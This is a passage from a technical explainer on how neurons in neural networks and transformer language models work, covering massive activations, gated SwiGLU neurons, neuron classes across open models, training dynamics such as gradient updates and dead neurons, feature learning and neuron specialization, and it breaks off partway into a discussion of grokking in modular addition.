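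Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain why the copied vectors are so similar. Suppose a token's vector has entries of 2,500 and −1,500 and thousands of others around 0.2. Its length is about 2,915. When normalization divides by this length, the two large entries become 0.86 and −0.51, and the ordinary ones fall below 0.0001. This removes almost everything that distinguished the token from others, so the result is nearly the same vector each time. The paper describes massive activations as "implicit parameters" for this reason.

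Massive activations seem to supply a constant that attention lacks. They don't just replace missing MLP biases, since GPT-2 has those biases and still develops massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which each attention head had an extra learned vector that it could always copy. This model performed as well as the standard one but developed no massive activations. The same seems to hold for OpenAI's gpt-oss, a much larger model with a similar mechanism. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found no massive activations in it.

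A model can learn to work without massive activations from the start, although zeroing them wrecks a model that already relies on them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models whose largest activations normally reached about 3,800. Adding a second normalization step after each layer reduced this to 520, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 10.1 to 9.8.

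Qiu and colleagues argue instead that large activations mostly rescale the rest of the vector, because a very large entry increases the length that RMSNorm divides by and so shrinks all the other entries. Their main evidence comes from what they call residual sinks, fixed dimensions with large values at almost every token. Very little of this nearly constant input reaches the neurons to set their thresholds, because the learned scale that RMSNorm applies to these dimensions is tiny, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1.

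The two teams also got different results without normalization. Both replaced RMSNorm with a function that treats each entry separately, which largely removed the extreme values. In Qiu and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model, the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216, and training worked only at the lowest learning rate they tried. In Sun, Canziani and colleagues' larger model, perplexity was 10.0, slightly better than the baseline. Differences in model size and training settings might explain this. Neither experiment measured individual neurons' thresholds, so the shared direction that Cao and colleagues found in the MLP inputs is more direct evidence of a substitute for biases there.

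### A threshold that depends on the current token

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies a transformer small enough to trace every input to a feature. It has one layer, about 2.9 million parameters, no normalization and no biases.

However, the model has a nearly constant input. It marks each token's position by adding a fixed vector of sine and cosine values to the stream. The slowest of these waves takes 65,536 positions to repeat, but the model reads only 1,024 tokens at a time. Over that range the slowest cosine falls only from 1 to about 0.995, so any neuron can use it in place of a bias.

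To break the MLP layer into features, the researchers trained a transcoder, a second network that predicts the layer's output from its input by way of 4,096 features. The transcoder does have biases. Its features also use an activation function called JumpReLU, which passes a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise gives zero. If a feature has bias b and JumpReLU threshold τ (tau), it fires when

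w·x > τ − b

The right-hand side is the feature's effective threshold. τ and b belong to the transcoder, not to the transformer. Their values depend partly on how the researchers prepared the data. Before training the transcoder, the researchers subtracted the average from each of its inputs, and afterwards they folded these averages into its parameters.

One of the features fires strongly on newlines and weakly on some other whitespace tokens. Its 50 strongest activations all come from repeated declarations in code, such as the lists of members in a Java class. Its direct weights from tokens and positions don't seem to match this pattern. The largest positive weights come from positions in the text, while the newline token has only a weak positive weight and the other whitespace tokens have the strongest negative weights.

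The explanation lies in how four inputs combine. The feature fires when

t + p₁ + p₂ + a > τ − b

Here t is the direct input from the current token, and p₁ is the direct input from its position. The other two inputs come through attention, p₂ from the positions the model attends to and a from the tokens at those positions.

The two position inputs almost cancel. Turner and colleagues plotted one against the other across 271 stretches of text and found a slope of −0.993, so when one rises, the other falls by nearly the same amount. Their sum is roughly constant and never more than about 30% of the effective threshold, so the large position weights together act as a modest bias.

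Moving everything except a to the right-hand side shows how much input the feature needs from attention:

a > (τ − b) − (p₁ + p₂) − t

This input comes from tokens such as "public" and ");", which indicate code. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar amounts of it, but they differ in t. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effective threshold is 10 and the positions add 2. For the feature to fire, a newline with t = 0.5 needs more than 7.5 from attention, and another whitespace token with t = −4 needs more than 12. If the surrounding code supplies 9, the feature fires only on the newline. If it supplies 13, the feature fires on both, but only weakly on the other token.

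The weights from whitespace tokens thus act as an extra negative bias that applies only when the current token is whitespace. This account covers one feature of a tiny model, and the transcoder only approximates the MLP layer, but the same algebra holds for any neuron with an inhibitory weight. In the three-pixel neuron with a bias of −1.5, the middle pixel must contribute more than 1.5 when both neighbours are dark, and more than 2.5 when one is bright.

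## Gated neurons in current language models

A plain neuron computes one weighted sum of its input. Each MLP neuron in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and many other recent language models computes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them, with one sum acting as a gate on the other. The product can be strongly negative or strongly positive, so a single gated neuron can push the residual stream in two opposite directions.

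### Two weighted sums

The most common design is SwiGLU:

a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

new stream = old stream + a d

Here x is the residual stream at one position, after normalization. The neuron has three lists of weights, g, u and d, each the same length as x.

The gate weights g produce the first sum, g·x. SiLU turns this sum into a multiplier that is close to g·x when the sum is large and positive, and close to zero when it is very negative. The up weights u produce the second sum, which passes through unchanged. The down weights d are the neuron's output weights. The layer has more neurons than the stream has entries, so the up matrix expands the vector and the down matrix shrinks it again, which is how they got their names. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) defines a neuron in such a model as one entry of the vector that enters the down matrix, and the value a is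 that entry.

Gating is older than transformers. In 2016, Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit, which uses a sigmoid as its gate. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer put this unit and several variants into the transformer's MLP layer and left out the biases. The variants included SwiGLU and GEGLU. GEGLU replaces SwiGLU's SiLU with GELU, and Google chose it for Gemma. The gated layers performed better than the ordinary ones, but Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the reasons remain poorly understood.

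### The four sign cases

Each of the two sums can be positive or negative, which gives four cases. The table shows the calculation for each case with sums of size 2 and 3.

| g·x | u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.24 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | −0.24 | 0.72 |

In the first two rows the gate is open, and the sign of u·x determines whether the layer adds or subtracts d. In the last two rows the gate is nearly shut, and the activation is much smaller and opposite in sign to u·x.

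An open gate with sum z lets through e^z times as much as a nearly shut gate with sum −z. The ratio is about 148 for z = 5 and 7.4 for z = 2, but only 1.6 for z = 0.5, so open and shut hardly differ when the gate sum is near zero. A nearly shut gate can also let through a large activation if u·x is large enough in magnitude. With g·x = −2 and u·x = −30, the activation is 7.2, which is larger than any in the table.

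Because the activation is positive when both sums are negative, as in the last row, one neuron can compute XOR, which no bias could do for the neuron with weights (1, 1). Suppose g and u are both (1, −1) and each input is 0 or 1. If the inputs are equal, both sums are 0 and so is the activation. For (1, 0) both sums are 1 and the activation is 0.73, and for (0, 1) both are −1 and the activation is 0.27. The neuron therefore fires only when exactly one input is active. With ReLU as the gate, the activation for (0, 1) would be 0.

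### Excitatory and inhibitory weights

The labels "excitatory" and "inhibitory" are meant for weights into a neuron with a single pre-activation, but a gated neuron has two. A weight raises or lowers one of them, and its effect on the activation depends on the other.

Whether a single input weight of a gated neuron is excitatory or inhibitory depends on the rest of the input. If an input has weight 1 in u and 0 in g, raising it by 1 raises the activation by 1.76 when g·x is 2 but lowers it by 0.24 when g·x is −2. The effect of a gate weight also depends on the sign of u·x. Raising g·x from 2 to 3 takes the activation from 5.28 to 8.57 when u·x is 3, and from −5.28 to −8.57 when u·x is −3.

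The sign of the activation is partly a convention. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that reversing the signs of both u and d doesn't change what the neuron does, because the activation and the vector it multiplies both change sign. Similarly, doubling u and halving d doubles every activation but leaves every contribution to the stream unchanged. Reversing g does change what the neuron does, because it opens the gate for inputs that used to shut it.

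The two signs of a neuron's activation still have different effects, so researchers study them separately as the neuron's two poles. At the positive pole the layer adds a multiple of d, and at the negative pole it subtracts one. Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in the language model OLMo-7B whose gate opens when the stream does not already favour "when" as the next word. If the stream also contains time-related words, u·x is negative, and the neuron subtracts d, which makes "when" more likely. If it contains no such words, u·x is positive, and the neuron adds d, which makes "when" even less likely. Each pole needs its own description, because one such as "fires when 'when' is absent" would cover both and miss that they have opposite effects.

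For some neurons, only one pole matters much. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose gate is open only when the activation is negative, so its strong contributions are all multiples of −d. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job (quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*).

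### What a neuron writes

An early account that covered both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the stream was *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, by Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021). They wrote the MLP layer, without biases, as

FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V

where f is an activation function such as ReLU. Each row of K is one neuron's input weights, which they called a key, and the matching row of V is its output weights, which they called a value. The layer compares the input with every key and adds up the values, each in proportion to how well its key matched. For example, if two neurons have activations of 2 and 0.5, the layer's output is twice the first value plus half the second.

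The formula closely resembles that of an older design, the neural memory, which converts the matches into shares that add up to 1. An MLP layer has no such step, which means that many values can contribute strongly at once, or none can.

In this account, both keys and values are parameters. A later paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), instead uses "key" for the activation, which changes with every input.

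Geva and colleagues compared neurons without gates to a memory, in which a neuron adds its value to the output when the input matches its key. A gated neuron has two keys, g and u, and the layer can subtract its value as well as add it. The comparison still helps, but matching a single key and adding a value doesn't describe every case.

### How inputs and outputs line up

g, u and d each have one entry for every entry of the stream, so anyone can compare them without running the model. Gerstner and Schütze did this for every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. They measured the cosine between each neuron's output weights and each of its two sets of input weights, then sorted the neurons into six classes, treating a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value was above 0.5.

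| | d lies along g, in either direction | d is roughly perpendicular to g |
|---|---|---|
| d points the same way as u | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| d points the opposite way to u | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| d is roughly perpendicular to u | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

The conditional classes are the easiest to follow in symbols. Suppose that u has length 1, that d equals u, and that g is perpendicular to both. Let c be the amount of the direction u in the stream, so that c = u·x if we ignore normalization. The neuron adds SiLU(g·x)c in that same direction, and the new amount is

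c + SiLU(g·x)c = c(1 + SiLU(g·x))

The neuron multiplies the existing amount, whether positive or negative, by 2.76 when g·x = 2 and by 0.76 when g·x = −2. This is conditional enrichment, in which the neuron amplifies one property of the stream when another is present. In conditional depletion, d is −u instead, so the factor becomes 1 − SiLU(g·x), and a gate sum of 1 leaves only 27% of the original amount.

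In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons had output weights that clearly lined up with at least one set of input weights, with a cosine of 0.5 as the cut-off. In layers 7 to 11, up to half did. Chance cannot explain this, because two random vectors with 3,000 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.02. More than 80% of these neurons belonged to the conditional enrichment class. Many of the other neurons showed the same pattern more weakly, below the cut-off.

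All 12 models showed a similar progression. Conditional enrichment dominated the early-middle layers, and in the last few layers the typical cosine between u and d turned negative. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add information related to what is already in the stream, such as "Dublin" when the stream contains "Ireland", and that the later ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next word. The cosines rarely came close to 1, which fits the first idea because it means the neurons seldom just repeat their input. But the researchers did not switch off any neurons to see how this affected the model. Their classes describe what the weights encode, and it remains a hypothesis that the model uses the neurons in this way.

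The pattern may also be specific to gated models. In GPT-2, whose neurons are ungated, previous work found that most of what Gerstner and Schütze call depletion neurons are in the earlier layers.

They also found that g and u are close to perpendicular in most neurons, yet often relate to the same concept. Two perpendicular vectors such as (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If g and u were both (1, 0), the activation would be positive whenever the first entry of x was positive, whatever the second. With g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), strong positive activations occur only when both entries are positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking, and it would let a neuron pick out a concept more precisely. (They describe the region for positive activations as the quarter where both entries are positive, but SiLU also gives weak positive ones where both are negative.)

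### Reading both ends of a neuron

Gerstner and Schütze examined one OLMo-7B neuron from each class. For each neuron, they converted the weights into scores for individual words and searched 20 million tokens of training text for the strongest activations.

The conditional depletion neuron fires when words such as "today" and "nowadays" are plausible next words and "these" is not yet among the candidates. Its output weights promote "these", which makes sense as the start of "these days". Someone who looked only at when it fires might call it a neuron for the present time. One of its examples is a sentence about how social media tools come and go. It counts as a depletion neuron because it pushes against the absence of "these", which the class name doesn't make obvious.

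The depletion neuron's output weights suppress "again" when its activation is positive and promote it when the activation is negative. Its gate and up weights point in roughly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.72. After the word "once", where "again" is a natural continuation, the stream already contains a little of "again". This makes the gate sum slightly negative and the up sum positive, as in the third row of the sign table. The activation is therefore weakly negative, and the neuron promotes "again", although its weights put it in the class of neurons that should reduce "again". With a ReLU gate, the neuron would add nothing here, so treating SiLU and GELU as smooth versions of ReLU, as researchers often had, misses this effect.

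Gerstner and Schütze chose these neurons from the last layers because they expected to be able to interpret them. Neurons in earlier layers may be much harder to describe by either their inputs or their outputs.

### Which activations matter

The "again" neuron shows that a weak activation can have an understandable effect, but not that weak activations matter much in total. In the Goodfire study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested their combined effect in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model. For each token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of the activations and raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

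They also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, as one would expect if a gated neuron can be useful at either extreme. A neuron that is weak on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so the experiment does not mean that 92.2% of the neurons are idle.

A 2.9% increase in average loss can hide larger damage to particular abilities. After the removal, Tigges and colleagues ran an experiment on restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations. The name fits the last row of the sign table, where both sums are negative and the activation is weak but positive. If the name refers to that row, at least some weak activations contribute to reasoning, and a cut-off based only on size would remove them along with the noise.

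An activation's size is also an imperfect guide to its effect. A neuron with an activation of 1 and output weights of length 3 adds more to the residual stream than one with an activation of 2 and output weights of length 1. Setting weak activations to zero is not always neutral either, because many of them could together act as a bias, much as massive activations do. Replacing each with its average, one of the interventions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, would keep that bias.

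The 7.8% figure excludes the shared expert, which processes every token, because the Goodfire team left it untouched. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, an outside group, inneratom-ai (2026), calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule when the shared expert is included. When the group ranked all the neurons together instead, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

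The group repeated the test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. They allowed each model's loss to rise by up to 2.9% and measured how many neurons it needed per token. In all four families of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
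| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Most activations on any one token are therefore dispensable, as Goodfire found, though by a smaller margin in these models. For tracing a whole computation neuron by neuron, the increase in the number of neurons matters more than the drop in the share.

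Strong activations usually need a large positive gate sum, a range where SiLU rises almost linearly. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tested the effect of suppressing this range in much smaller trained SwiGLU models, with 9 million and 30 million parameters. Both sizes performed worse. A model trained with a different gate might not need this range.

### Moving outputs to other layers

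Several earlier studies observed that representations seem to change from layer to layer. If the residual stream used a different code in each layer, a neuron's output weights could be interpreted only at that neuron's layer. It would then be hard to compare neurons in different layers, or to say what a neuron in layer 5 contributes to a prediction made after layer 32.

In work published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap tested this by adding neurons' outputs to the stream at other layers. The vector d is a direction in the stream, which all layers share. If later layers respond to that direction in the same way wherever it enters, moving it should leave its effect on the model's output much the same. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and describe neurons as writing in "an approximately fixed basis".

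This is compatible with the earlier observations. The contents of the stream can change a great deal between layers, as each layer adds and removes information, while a given direction keeps the same meaning. The depletion neurons that Gerstner and Schütze found in the last layers would depend on directions keeping their meaning, if these neurons serve to remove what earlier ones added.

The test covers only d, because moving a neuron's output leaves its gate and up weights, g and u, in place. With the same g and u, a neuron at another layer would receive a different stream and might fire on different text. Because of normalization, a moved output can also change in strength. For example, an added vector of length 1 makes up a tenth of a stream of length 10 but only a hundredth of one of length 100.

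In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour, and they usually have to derive it from labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap used neurons' output weights as steering vectors without further training, and report that these weights steered models about as well as trained methods did. The output weights thus influence behaviour even when a researcher adds them directly, without the neuron's gate.

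## How training writes a feature into the parameters

A network's weights usually start as small random numbers. Gradient descent then adjusts every parameter many thousands of times, without anyone specifying which feature each neuron should detect. Each adjustment to a neuron depends on its input, the slope of its activation function and an error signal from later layers.

### The update for one neuron

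A neuron's input weights and bias affect the loss L only through its activation a. Let δ (delta) be the error signal, the rate at which L rises as the activation rises:

δ = ∂L/∂a

Since a = φ(z) and z = w·x + b, the chain rule of calculus gives the gradients for the weights and the bias:

∂L/∂w = δ φ′(z) x

∂L/∂b = δ φ′(z)

Here φ′(z) is the slope of the activation function at z. The bias gradient has no x because a bias acts like a weight on an input that is always 1. Gradient descent subtracts a multiple of each gradient, and the learning rate η (eta) sets the size of that multiple:

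w ← w − η δ φ′(z) x

b ← b − η δ φ′(z)

When a ReLU neuron is firing, φ′(z) is 1. If a larger output on this input would lower the loss, δ is negative, so the update adds a multiple of x to the weights and raises the bias. The neuron will then respond more strongly to similar inputs. If a larger output would raise the loss, δ is positive, so the update subtracts a multiple of x from the weights and lowers the bias.

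These changes accumulate, so after plain gradient descent a first-layer neuron's weights equal their starting values plus a weighted sum of the training inputs. This is why the weights can look like a template. The optimizers that train large models also rescale the updates, which makes the relation between the weights and the training inputs less direct.

### Learning an inhibitory weight

Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights (0.5, 0.5) and a bias of 0. The target output is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). The loss is half the squared error, summed over both inputs, so δ for each input is the output minus the target.

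At the start, the neuron outputs 0.5 for (1, 0), so δ = −0.5. It outputs 1 for (1, 1), so δ = 1. The gradient for the weights is

−0.5 × (1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1) = (0.5, 1)

and the gradient for the bias is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first step gives weights of (0.4, 0.3) and a bias of −0.1. The table follows the next few steps.

| Step | First weight | Second weight | Bias | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (1, 1) |
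|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.448 | 0.076 | −0.052 | 0.396 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 0.474 | −0.018 | −0.026 | 0.449 | 0.430 |

On the fourth step the second weight turns negative, so the neuron has learned an inhibitory connection. The first input is active in both examples, and their errors push the first weight in opposite directions, so they partly cancel. The second input is active only in (1, 1), where the neuron fires too much, so every step lowers the second weight.

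With more training, the weights approach (0.75, −1) and the bias approaches 0.25. These values give exactly the right output for every training input. The neuron also outputs 0.25 for (0, 0), which training didn't correct because it never included that input.

### Dead neurons

A larger learning rate stops the same neuron from learning after one step. At a rate of 0.5, the first step gives weights of (0.25, 0) and a bias of −0.25. The pre-activation is now 0 for both inputs, so the neuron outputs 0 for both. ReLU has no single slope at 0, and software normally uses a slope of 0 there. Both gradients are therefore 0, and the neuron never changes again, although its output for (1, 0) is still wrong. At a rate of 0.6, the pre-activations would be −0.1 and −0.2, and the gradients would be 0 regardless of the slope the software uses at 0.

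Such a neuron is dead, but only on its training inputs. The input (2, 0) would give a pre-activation of 0.25 and make it fire. In a hidden layer, a dead neuron can become active again if training changes the earlier layers enough to raise its pre-activation above zero. GELU and SiLU reduce the problem because their slopes are rarely zero. SiLU has a slope of 0.5 at z = 0, so a SiLU neuron with the same weights and bias would keep learning.

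### Where the error signal comes from

In the example, the target directly determined δ. A hidden neuron has no target of its own. Its error signal is a sum over the neurons k in the next layer that receive its output:

δ = Σₖ δₖ φ′(zₖ) vₖ

where vₖ is the weight from the hidden neuron to neuron k. This step, which passes error signals backwards through the network, gives backpropagation its name.

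Suppose two hidden neurons receive the same input and feed one output neuron. The output is too low and has an error signal of −1, and both hidden neurons' activation functions have a slope of 1. If the hidden neurons' outgoing weights are 2 and −2, their error signals are −2 and 2. Training then moves the first neuron's input weights towards the input and the second's away from it. The same example pushes the two neurons towards opposite features because their outgoing weights have opposite signs.

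The random starting weights partly determine which feature each neuron learns to detect. Two neurons that start with identical input and output weights would receive identical updates and remain copies of each other.

In a transformer, an MLP neuron adds a d to the residual stream. If r is the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream after the layer, then

δ = d·r

∂L/∂d = a r

So the output weights d move in the direction −r, the change to the stream that would lower the loss, and they move further when the neuron fires more strongly. The neuron's input and output weights therefore develop together, because the input weights determine which examples shape the output weights, which in turn determine the error signal for the input weights.

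In a gated neuron, the two lists of input weights also depend on each other:

∂L/∂g = δ SiLU′(g·x)(u·x) x

∂L/∂u = δ SiLU(g·x) x

Training on an input x hardly changes the up weights u when the gate's output is near zero, and hardly changes the gate weights g when u·x is near zero.

### Strong patterns come first

These equations describe one training step but not the order in which features appear. To study that order, theorists often use linear networks, which have no activation functions. In 2014, Saxe and colleagues derived how the weights of such networks change during training, for simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights. The networks learned one pattern after another, starting with the strongest, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues recount in their review of the field, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). A pattern's strength here is a singular value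 of the matrix of correlations between inputs and desired outputs. It measures how closely a mixture of inputs is related to a mixture of desired outputs.

A chain of two weights, u and v, shows why. It outputs uvx, and the task is to make the product p = uv equal to a strength s. If the two weights start equal, very small steps of gradient descent make p grow at the rate

dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

Growth is slow while p is small, because each weight's gradient has the other weight as a factor. It then speeds up, and levels off as p approaches the pattern's strength, s. Starting from p = 0.001, a pattern of strength 4 is half learned at time 1.04 and a pattern of strength 1 at time 3.45. When the stronger pattern is half learned, the weaker one has reached less than 1% of its final strength.

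Simon and colleagues report that networks with activation functions often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complex ones. Smaller starting weights and greater depth increase this tendency. Whether a feature is "strong" depends on the training data, not on what a person would consider important.

### Lazy and rich training

A network can also reduce its loss without learning new features. Suppose 10,000 hidden neurons feed one output, and training has to raise that output by 1. Each activation has to shift by only 0.01 in the helpful direction if every outgoing weight has size 0.01, but by 1 if every outgoing weight has size 0.0001.

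In the first case the hidden neurons end up detecting almost exactly what they detected at random initialization. Chizat and colleagues called this lazy training. The network then behaves like the first terms of a Taylor expansion around its starting parameters θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f is the gradient with respect to the parameters. This is linear in θ, which makes lazy training easy to analyse. In rich training the hidden activations change substantially, and neurons come to detect patterns in the data.

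Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network of 200 hidden ReLU neurons learns to imitate one with three. A constant multiplies the 200-neuron network's output. When this constant was 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three neurons. When it was 30, the loss still fell, but the weights barely moved, so inspecting them after training would mostly show their random starting values.

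According to Simon and colleagues, researchers dispute the definition of feature learning but agree that it requires at least a change in the hidden activations for a given input during training. The most heavily analysed kind of training does not meet this requirement, and analyses of it tend to overestimate how much data networks need.

### Weights and average gradients

In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022; later version in *Science*, 2024), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues proposed a general rule for how rich training changes a layer's weights. They trained a network to recognize glasses in photographs of faces, once with its first layer fixed at random values and once with every layer trainable. Both versions fitted the training images equally well, but the second made far fewer mistakes on new images, and its first-layer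 weights had become large on the pixels where glasses appear.

Their rule compares two matrices. If W is a layer's weight matrix, with one row per neuron, the first matrix is WᵀW. Its i-th diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on input i across all neurons. The second is the average gradient outer product, which for the first layer is

(1/n) Σₚ ∇f(xₚ) ∇f(xₚ)ᵀ

Here ∇f(xₚ) lists how sensitive the network's output is to a small change in each entry of training example xₚ. The i-th diagonal entry is therefore the average squared sensitivity to input i. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that training makes the two matrices proportional, so that the inputs with the most influence on the output get the largest weights.

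For a network with one hidden ReLU neuron, the rule holds automatically. If the output is c ReLU(w·x), the gradient is cw when the neuron fires and zero otherwise. If the neuron fires on a share q of inputs, the average gradient outer product is c²q wwᵀ, which is proportional to wwᵀ. For two neurons that have different directions and never fire together, the two matrices are proportional only if c²q is the same for both neurons, so whether the rule holds depends on how training balances the neurons against each other.

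In four tasks on photographs of faces, the correlation between the two first-layer matrices was at least 0.97. Across 121 smaller classification tasks, which used networks with five hidden layers, the median was above 0.85. The setup of these tests favoured the rule, because the researchers started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the starting weights before comparing the matrices.

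The rule also exposes unintended features. One network learned to distinguish trucks from planes in images where every truck had a gold star in the corner and every plane a black one. Its weights concentrated entirely on the star. Another network detected lipstick with 90.79% accuracy, but its weights were large around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person reduced accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. The weights alone were only suggestive evidence that the network used the eyes, but the eye replacement test shows that it did.

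Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the rule only in special cases, such as a layer that starts at zero and learns from a single example. In that case every update is a multiple of the input x, so both matrices must be multiples of xxᵀ. Another proof covers ReLU networks whose later layers are random and infinitely wide. Simon and colleagues call the rule a heuristic that is inexact but often strikingly accurate, and say theory only partly explains it.

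Even an exact match would not determine which neuron detects which feature. Two neurons with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same WᵀW as two neurons with weights (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron in the first pair responds to a single input, while each neuron in the second combines both.

### Neurons that specialize

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which this difference matters. Each input has 60 entries and belongs to one of 25 clusters. In an input from cluster 7, for example, entry 7 is close to 1 and the other entries among the first 25 are close to 0. The desired output depends only on entry 32, the seventh of the next 25, through a fixed curve such as a sine. The last ten entries are noise. The network has to identify the cluster and read the entry that determines the output for that cluster, but the training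 data do not label the clusters.

The networks had one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons and trained on 500,000 examples. For each neuron, the researchers measured how much of the weight vector lies on the two entries that belong to a single cluster c:

S = √(w_c² + w_{25+c}²) / |w|

A neuron's own cluster is the one with the highest value, and the neuron counts as specialized if S is at least 0.9. A second score, M, measures whether the neuron also fires mainly on that cluster. M is the neuron's average squared activation on its own cluster, divided by the sum of its average squared activations on all 25 clusters.

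The table gives results for four activation functions. ReGLU is a gated design like SwiGLU, with ReLU as the gate. The second column gives the number of most important neurons, meaning the smallest set that accounts for 99.9% of the total importance. For an ungated neuron, importance is the length of its input weight vector times the size of its output weight. The third column gives the share of these neurons that specialized.

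| Activation function | Important neurons | Specialized | Specialized neurons with M above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 15.7% | 65.7% |
| GELU | 431 | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44.3% | 95.6% |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 57.7% | 71.8% |

Almost no neurons counted as specialized when the researchers gave their weights random directions. Multiplying the last two columns shows that about 10% of the important ReLU neurons, 36% of the GELU neurons and just over 40% of the gated neurons were specialized and fired mainly on their own cluster. In a harder version, with 50 clusters whose directions overlapped, the shares ranged from 22% for ReLU to 75% for ReGLU.

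A specialized neuron can still fire on every cluster, depending on its threshold. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weight of 0.2 on entry 7, a weight of 1 on entry 32 and no bias has an S of 1. But entry 32 varies just as widely in every cluster, so the neuron fires on about half the inputs from each. If the weight on entry 7 is instead 3 and the bias is −3, the 3 from entry 7 cancels the bias in cluster 7, and the neuron fires there whenever entry 32 is positive. In any other cluster, entry 32 would need to exceed about 3, which happens on roughly one input in 400.

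Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved that neurons specialize under certain conditions: very small starting weights, unlimited data, one ReLU layer and the same cubic curve in each cluster. Early in training, the network's output is close to zero, so neurons hardly affect one another. Each moves in whatever direction makes its activation correlate most with the desired output. This correlation contains a cubic term for each cluster, so it is larger when a neuron's weight is concentrated on one cluster. Putting all the weight on one cluster gives 1³ = 1, while splitting it evenly between two gives 0.71³ + 0.71³, or only about 0.71. The neuron's random starting direction determines which cluster it specializes in, and each cluster is equally likely. By their formula, 156 neurons give at least a 95% chance of covering all 25 clusters. The theorem covers only the direction of the weights early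 in training, not whether the neuron fires on its own cluster alone.

Specialization also improved predictions. The researchers compared the networks with a recursive feature machine, a method from Radhakrishnan and colleagues that has no neurons and reweights its inputs using the average gradient outer product. The machine did about as well as the networks with one or two clusters, but worse with more. Its single matrix can represent that entries 26 to 50 all matter, but not that entry 32 matters only in cluster 7. When the researchers supplied the clusters and fitted the machine to each one separately, it did better than the networks.

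These results come from artificial data with well-separated clusters and a network with one hidden layer. Text has no such clusters, and even in this setting, most of the important ReLU neurons did not specialize.

### Following a feature through training

Researchers studying modular addition, an older case, read a network's features from its weights and then traced how training had put them there. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so the answer for 100 + 50 is 37. The model had 512 ReLU neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

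One network soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on pairs left out of training. Its accuracy on those pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

The model had learned to treat addition as rotation. It represents each number a as an angle 2πka/113 on a circle, where k is a frequency, the number of turns the angle makes as a goes from 0 to 113. If w stands for 2πk/113, the attention and MLP layers combine the two numbers through identities such as

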